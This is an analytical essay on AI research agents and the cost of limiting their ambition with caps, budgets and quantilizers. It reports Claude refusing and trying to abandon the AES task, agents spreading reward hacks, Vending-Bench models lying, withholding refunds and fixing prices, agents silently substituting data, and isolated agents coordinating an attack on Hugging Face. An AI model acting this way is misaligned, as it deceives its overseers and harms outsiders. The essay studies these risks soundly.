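OpenAI divided the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents into groups whose members could message one another, so the agents were not making 10,000 separate attempts. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. Staff later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The group that solved the problem had received this kind of help. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 270 per agent.

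This schedule resembles the one that worked best in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, where students thought alone before joining a group. Working separately keeps the attempts varied, and pooling the results stops everyone from repeating the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Long-running Claude* recommends that agents keep a written log of failed approaches, because later sessions otherwise repeat them.

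OpenAI also committed its agents in stages. It first started agents on every unsolved prize problem, a few other important questions and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions in about 50 hours by showing that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. The easier question had used about 5,000 agent-hours, while the final group could have used up to 880,000.

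The HAWK agents shared their work too. Two of them examined the idea behind the attack. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after many messages they agreed that it did. A single agent might have dropped the idea.

In the enzyme search, one agent planned and carried out each task and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks, and one of these led to the CRISPR-like repeats. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed the pattern, counted the repeats and checked the scientific literature before reporting it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software sorts DNA by features people choose in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to look for.

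A narrow limit on scope could therefore have prevented the discovery, though the agents didn't need an unlimited budget or a goal of their own. Anthropic also combined freedom with limits when it asked Claude to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Claude decided where on each target the proteins should bind and which design software to use, while Anthropic capped the computing at 12,500 processor-hours over 48 hours in one version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

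### Where the ambition came from

None of these projects used a fully open-ended agent, because people set the goal each time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the Navier–Stokes agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

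The AES attack is the clearest case, because Claude kept trying to do something easier. At first it refused to work on the problem, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to give up too early, and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. When the researcher asked for an attack on seven rounds, Claude spent several hours looking for simple attacks. By the next morning it had asked to switch to another cipher. The researcher refused, and Claude found the key idea three days after the last prompt.

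An agent free to change its goal would probably have abandoned AES within a day. The people were more ambitious than the model, and the search continued because they refused to change the target. Some targets are hopeless, though, so a fixed goal isn't always better. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a review of the field, describes a system called SAGA that revises its goal when early results suggest the first one is unproductive. Such a system would need to tell a hopeless problem from a hard one, which Claude failed to do with AES.

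Mathematical problems also have a natural end, because an agent gains nothing by continuing once a proof is complete and correct. The mathematical results of 2026 show that agents can reach extremely ambitious goals, but not that they need unlimited goals to do so.

*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* compared open objectives with narrower ones on three scientific problems. In one setup, an AI system received an open objective and worked without interruption. In the other, experts fixed the scope, supplied clean data and used AI as an assistant for coding and analysis. The autonomous systems all failed on the first two problems, and only one, Kosmos, succeeded on the third, where it beat a human expert. Some systems left out data or substituted other data without reporting it.

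The study tested only three problems, which is too few for a firm conclusion, and its general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5, are no longer the newest. The experts supplied better data as well as a narrower task, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the objective.

Most recent discoveries by AI have been in areas where people can verify an answer relatively quickly, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. The HAWK attack was easy to test because the researcher could run it from start to finish. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went. Adding agents to a project like this would leave more claims waiting for someone to check them.

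### Disputes over credit

OpenAI's effort began on September 1, after its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had in fact solved a related problem, showing that a fluid without viscosity can break down when an outside force acts on it. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work.

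OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve their version of the problem, but says its own agents solved a different version, one with no outside force. It also says it accessed no specific user's data. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement.

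Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour was useful. Someone who believes that others have just solved a problem will think it more likely to be solvable and be willing to put more resources into it. So although the Navier–Stokes result is strong evidence that agents can solve a very hard problem, it is only weak evidence that they can choose which one to work on.

The dispute over the enzyme system is about how much humans helped as well as who found it first. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' direction as only "high-level". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying them,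 and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than Anthropic suggests, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

Anthropic denies that its team learned from Mestre's conversations with Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Outsiders can't yet compare the two pieces of work because Mestre's is unpublished.

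Other biologists question whether the result counts as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

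Both views fit the record. The agents searched for 21.5 hours without human input, but specialists chose an enzyme family that had produced useful tools before and decided which of the 19 reports to pursue in the laboratory.

### Failed searches are missing

Laboratories announce their successes but seldom report the searches that found nothing, so we can't calculate how often agents succeed. Venture capital databases that omit failed startups have the same problem, but it is probably worse for AI agents because outsiders can't count the attempts.

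The cost of a single success can therefore be misleading. The HAWK attack cost $100,000. If Anthropic had spent the same amount on each of nine other schemes and found nothing, the one success would really have cost $1 million. Anthropic did describe less impressive attacks on three other cryptographic methods, including the SHA-1 hash function, which improved on earlier attacks by less than a factor of ten. It did not list any methods on which Claude made no progress.

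OpenAI's token counts are a better clue. It used about 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens, or 57%, on problems other than Navier–Stokes. It reported no solution to any of the other five prize problems then open. But staff moved agents off those problems after the early success, so we should count those attempts as abandoned rather than failed. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than three months later, so at least one of the problems was within AI's reach.

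### Can agents choose what to try?

Choosing an experiment and choosing a research project seem to be different skills. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well participants chose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

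In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the second skill by having models pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges and 50% for guessing. If the pairs were random and the quality scores followed a bell curve, 60% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.3 with the experts' verdicts, and 77% to about 0.75.

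With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to 50% and one scored below it.

In TasteVal, the model sees the result of each experiment and can change course, while in TASTE it has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. TASTE also scores the model against experts' opinions, which may themselves be poor predictors, as venture partners' scores were. Still, the results suggest that agents are better at allocating a budget within a project than at choosing which projects to fund. A funder would do better to pay for small tests and renew the projects that produce results than to choose projects based on a model's first impressions.

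### Why a thousand agents are fewer than a thousand bets

Another attempt helps only if it could turn out differently from the earlier ones. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same guesses, and even different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

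People who rely on the same model also tend to come up with similar ideas. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) examined an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who had used ChatGPT independently named their toy Build-a-Breeze Castle.

Models also repeat themselves when they generate research ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 ideas on a topic. Only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. If the value of ideas follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3, the best of 200 independent ideas is typically a tenth as valuable as the best of 4,000. A funder who paid to test all 4,000 of the model's ideas would spend twenty times as much as necessary to get the same best result.

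These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may produce more varied ideas. Projects from 2026 provide mixed evidence. In its first runs on AES, Claude came to believe the task was hopeless, and a thousand more copies with the same instructions would probably have given up too. But the two agents that examined the key idea for HAWK reached opposite conclusions, so copies of a model can differ in useful ways. OpenAI deliberately increased variety by giving its groups different versions of the problem and encouraging them to try different approaches.

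Agents that communicate can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

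A funder could then see hundreds of apparent successes that all depend on the same trick. Review by other agents, as in the enzyme search, is less reliable if the reviewers have learned the trick too. A check that the agents can't influence, such as a proof in Lean or a laboratory experiment, is much safer. Funders can also keep some groups apart for longer, though those groups will waste more effort on mistakes that others have already made.

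### Agents that run businesses

Running a business is closer to an open-ended task than proving a theorem is, because there is always more profit to make. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery dates or got stuck on something irrelevant, and the models rarely recovered.

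Running a real shop proved harder for a Claude model, which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put in charge of a small one in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts too freely and did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. In a second trial later that year, newer models largely stopped the losses. Anthropic credited much of this to simple procedures, such as making Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

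Later models earned more, sometimes dishonestly. In a longer simulation, Andon Labs told models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance at the end of a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, a record when Andon Labs published *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* in February 2026. It also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. In a version with rival vending machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement.

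The customers and suppliers were simulated, so the model harmed nobody, and several newer models have since replaced it. But the model was told to maximise profit by any means, which is close to the kind of goal that worries safety researchers, and it broke rules that a human shopkeeper would be expected to follow. These trials test whether an agent can stay competent and honest for months. They can't show whether an open-ended agent would find more outliers than a limited one, because a vending machine can't return thousands of times what it cost.

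## What would limits on ambition cost an AI agent?

If payoffs follow a power law, we can calculate much of what an agent gives up by aiming lower. The loss depends heavily on whether the limit applies to what the agent spends or to what it tries to achieve.

### The case for open-ended agents

At a tail exponent of 1.3, results above ten times the minimum account for half of the total value, and reaching them may take more persistence than a funder will pay for. Suppose a funder reviews its projects at intervals and renews 90% of the remaining future outliers each time. After three reviews, 73% of the original outliers still have funding, and after ten only 35% do, whereas an agent that never needs renewal would keep all of them.

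An open-ended agent can also reinvest without asking. If its business grows by 10% a month, it will be 31 times as large after three years. If the agent has to wait one month in every four for someone to approve the next budget, the business will be only 13 times as large.

Limits could also make a firm lose its market. Suppose two firms make independent attempts of the same quality, and the firm with the best single result wins every customer. Each firm's chance of winning then equals its share of the attempts. If limits cut one firm's attempts by a fifth, its chance would fall from 50% to 44%. A firm that settled for its first result above ten times the minimum would do far worse. It would make about 20 attempts on average, and would beat the best of a rival's 1,000 attempts only about 2% of the time.

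*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* objects more generally that weaker optimisation lowers an agent's performance at everything, so it is unlikely to be an efficient way to make AI safe.

These arguments are strongest in a race where reviews are slow or often wrong. Reinvestment requires only that profits return to the business, and a funder who approves budgets quickly can ensure this without giving the agent control of the money. People can also provide persistence, as they did in the attack on AES. Few markets go entirely to whoever has the best result.

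### The price of an outcome cap

Suppose first that an outcome cap simply removes all value above a level c. The average amount by which results exceed c, counting those below it as zero, is the area under the tail beyond c:

∫ x^(−*a*) dx from c to infinity = c^(1−*a*)/(*a* − 1).

Dividing by the mean, *a*/(*a* − 1), gives

share of value lost = c^(1−*a*)/*a*.

| Tail exponent *a* | Cap at 10 times the minimum | Cap at 100 | Cap at 1,000 |
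|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 85% | 76% | 67% |
| 1.3 | 39% | 19% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

At *a* = 1.3, results above 10 account for half of the total value. A cap at 10 removes only 39% of the total, because each of those results still counts as 10. Each tenfold increase in the cap halves the loss. At *a* = 1.05, even a cap at 1,000 removes two thirds of the value.

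A very high cap removes less value if payoffs are lognormal than if they follow a power law. If payoffs are lognormal with the spread of the simulated startups after ten years, a cap at 1,000 times the median would remove 4% of the value, compared with 8% under a power law with *a* = 1.3. A cap at 10 times the median would remove more under the lognormal, 63% compared with 33%.

An agent that gives no weight to success beyond the cap can still get results well above it. If it tries one idea after another and stops at the first result above 10, that result averages 43 at *a* = 1.3, because results above any threshold average 4.3 times the threshold. The agent needs about 20 attempts to get there, and the best of 20 attempts averages around 40. Stopping at "good enough" therefore loses nothing compared with making 20 attempts and keeping the best, though the agent forgoes whatever it might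 have found in a thousand attempts.

The cap lowers returns by changing which projects the agent chooses. Suppose one project is certain to return 10, and another has a 10% chance of returning 1,000 and otherwise returns nothing. If the cap makes the agent count any return above 10 as 10, it values the second project at 1. It therefore chooses the first and gives up an average return of 100 for a return of 10.

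A cap can also distort how the agent treats losses if the designer limits all rewards to a fixed range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent, which would then have no reason to consider huge gains or losses. A designer who wants only to limit ambition should leave losses uncapped.

A gentler alternative is to make an agent value each extra gain less than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources this way, so they would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI with bad goals might then accept a modest payment rather than gamble on a rebellion that would probably fail. Forethought argues that an AI with good goals would still be useful.

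The same caution would be expensive in an agent that picks investments. If an agent values money by its square root, a project with *a* = 1.3 and an average return of 4.3 is worth only 2.6 to it. It would refuse to pay 3 for the project, although a funder with hundreds of similar projects should pay that. The funder would want an agent that is cautious about gaining resources for itself but not about the funder's returns, and it may be difficult to train one attitude without the other.

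### What a budget gives up

A limit on money or time reduces value only when a project needs more than the limit allows. If the effort a project needs is unrelated to its value, a budget that cuts off 10% of projects loses 10% of the value, whatever the tail exponent *a*. If instead only the best 1% of projects exceed the budget, the funder loses 35% of the value at *a* = 1.3. The funder can reduce this loss by funding projects in stages.

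A funder can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training in which outcomes beyond a set horizon have no effect on the model, so training never rewards an elaborate scheme whose benefits come later. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which this approach, combined with human approval of individual steps, avoided multi-step cheating by language-model agents. The limit need not hurt performance within the horizon. For longer projects, people would have to decide which early steps to approve, so the result would depend on their foresight.

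### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a minimum standard. That could include building a maximiser, since a maximiser is very likely to meet the standard. To avoid this, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the best fraction q. This makes each option in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Expected harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody knows which options are harmful. If an ordinary choice has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

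If the ordinary options follow a power law and the agent ranks them correctly, its expected value is q^(−1/*a*) times the ordinary average.

| Best fraction q | Value, *a* = 1.05 | Value, *a* = 1.3 | Value, *a* = 2 | Maximum increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 6 times | 3 times | 10-fold |
| 1% | 80 times | 35 times | 10 times | 100-fold |
| 0.1% | 720 times | 203 times | 32 times | 1,000-fold |

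The harm limit always rises faster than the value, but the gap is smaller when the tail is heavy. Quantilizers therefore seem most suitable in the fields where outcome caps give up the most value.

The 35-fold figure holds only if the agent can tell in advance which options will turn out best, which venture investors can't do. Suppose payoffs are lognormal with the same spread as the simulated startups after ten years, and the agent's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of the payoff. Choosing from the best-scored 1% then yields only about four times the average value. With a correlation of 0.1, like that of the venture partners' scores, it yields 1.7 times the average, and in both cases the potential increase in harm is still 100-fold.

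A quantilizer can also only pick outliers that are among the options people ordinarily try. If none of those options returns more than ten times the minimum, a 1% quantilizer averages about 9 times the minimum, compared with 150 times under the full power law. Widening the list of options brings the outliers back, but it may also add dangerous plans that people would never have tried. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

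Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes three successive steps at q = 10%, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. If it picks a whole plan at random from the best 10%, the limit is 10 times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, under an assumption about how the harms of different steps relate. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its formal study of decision rules that tend to seek power, so choosing at random among good options doesn't guarantee that an agent won't seek power.

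Limiting the number of options an agent can consider gives much the same protection as a 1% quantilizer. If the agent draws 100 ordinary options at random and carries out only the best, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single random draw, which is also the quantilizer's limit. At *a* = 1.3, the expected value is nearly the same, at 136 times the minimum compared with 150 for the quantilizer. The protection disappears if the agent carries out all 100 options to compare them, or learns from each attempt how to find more extreme ones.

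### When the highest score is a mistake

So far we have assumed that the agent's scores are at least fairly reliable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased, because that option is likely to be one that was overestimated. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 such options, it averages 2.5.

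The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. They recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate towards what is typical of such options. If value and error follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any apparent advantage is, on average, error.

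When tails are heavy, the result depends on whether the value or the error has the heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues treat an agent's score as the true value plus an error, and study the expected true value when the score exceeds a very high threshold. If the value and error are independent, the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected value falls back to its ordinary average, because an extreme score then almost certainly comes from an extreme error. They call this second case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

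*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses what happens when both value and error follow power laws. A high score is an excellent guide to value when the error has the thinner tail, but score and value become negatively correlated among the top candidates when the error's tail is much thicker. The proof requires tail exponents above 2, but the relative thickness of the tails has a similar effect at lower exponents.

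Suppose value has an exponent of *a* = 1.3, and scores above 10 include one error for every ten real results. If the errors have an exponent of 2, they account for about 0.4% of scores above 1,000. If their exponent is 0.8, they account for half of the scores above 1,000 and about 91% of those above 100,000. Heavy-tailed value therefore makes ambition safer when people can check results well, as they can with a proof in Lean, but with a poor check, a longer search may mostly find errors.

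El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

Developers often try to control such errors by penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour. The usual penalty, KL divergence, averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose a model behaves normally except that, with probability 5/t, it does something that scores above t. This raises its average score by at least about 5, however large t is. But if scores follow a power law, the penalty shrinks roughly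 in proportion to (ln t)/t as t grows. The model can get a high average score with almost no penalty, without being any more useful.

A quantilizer avoids this problem by limiting how much more likely any option can become. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Rényi penalties, which penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. They proved that these penalties limit the expected score for a class of heavy tails that are lighter than a power law. The strictest Rényi penalty limits the largest increase in any option's probability, as a quantilizer does.

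Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. But light tails don't guarantee a good outcome if the errors depend on the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a case in which the largest errors occur where the value is lowest. Selecting for high scores then drives the value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

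Errors that follow a bell curve can do harm too. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers an AI model that writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more. The top wrong answer then catches up with the top right one at roughly

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

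If the means differ by 1, this happens at about 3,000 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and at about seven when they differ by 0.5.

This problem seems uncommon in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a 2024 data set with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. Choosing from fewer answers raised accuracy by about nine percentage points on average in those six cases, but by less than one point across all 65. However, answers that are either right or wrong have no outliers, so the study can't show how often errors would hide a hugely valuable result.

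### Losses beyond the stake

An agent with a $1 million budget can do far more than $1 million of damage to people who never agreed to the bet. If an attack as cheap as Anthropic's attack on HAWK worked against a widely used signature scheme, it could cost the scheme's users many times what the attacker spent.

A funder may profit from bets that do more harm than good when others bear the damage. Suppose each agent costs $1 million and returns $3 million on average, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage to outsiders. The funder expects a profit of $2 million per agent, while outsiders expect to lose $5 million. Making the funder liable for the damage helps only if it can afford to pay. If it has $500 million in assets and no insurance, it expects to pay only $500,000 per agent, and the bet remains profitable.

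It may also be unclear who should pay for harm an agent causes, since its owner, its developer and the person who set its task can each blame the others. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* warns that reckless agents could create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is accountable for the harm.

Running more agents raises the chance of a rare success, but it also makes this problem worse. If each agent independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, 100 agents have about a 10% chance of causing at least one, and 1,000 agents have about a 63% chance. A funder's successes can pay for its failures, but an agent that discovers a useful drug doesn't undo the harm done by another that disables a hospital's computers.

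A budget reduces this risk only to the extent that causing harm requires money. Limiting an agent's scope is more direct, for example by denying it access to outside networks or requiring a person's approval before it publishes software. How much these limits hinder an agent depends on its work. A ban on contacting strangers would barely affect a mathematician's agent, but it would keep an agent that sells products from reaching customers.

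### Many limited agents acting as one

Limits on single agents may not limit what a group of them can do. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

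A group of agents can exceed its members' limits even if every member obeys them. If 1,000 agents each stop after earning $1 million, together they can earn $1 billion. The cap may prevent any single extraordinary success, but it does little to limit the group's total wealth or influence. Time limits also do little if each agent can hand its work to a successor before it stops, and these same handoffs make it possible to divide long research projects.

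The risks from quantilizers add up in a similar way. Suppose 100 quantilizers, each with q = 1%, propose a plan, and the funder carries out the one with the highest score. That plan can be up to 10,000 times as likely as it would be under ordinary behaviour, because the quantilizers select first and the funder then selects among their proposals. If all 100 agents carry out their plans instead, the total expected harm can also be up to 10,000 times that of one ordinary choice.

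The funder's rule for renewing projects can make the portfolio pursue profit without limit, even if no single agent has that goal. This happens if the funder always gives more money to the agents that report the highest profits and lets them spend those profits on more agents. Agents that cheat or harm outsiders to raise their profits will also receive more money, unless the funder checks how they earned those profits.

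To keep the portfolio bounded, a funder has to limit total spending, the number of agents and their combined access to outside systems. It also has to control the agents' earnings and their ability to start new agents. Sharing ideas helped with both HAWK and Navier–Stokes, and keeping the agents apart gives up that benefit. The funder can recover some of it by having people pass findings between groups.
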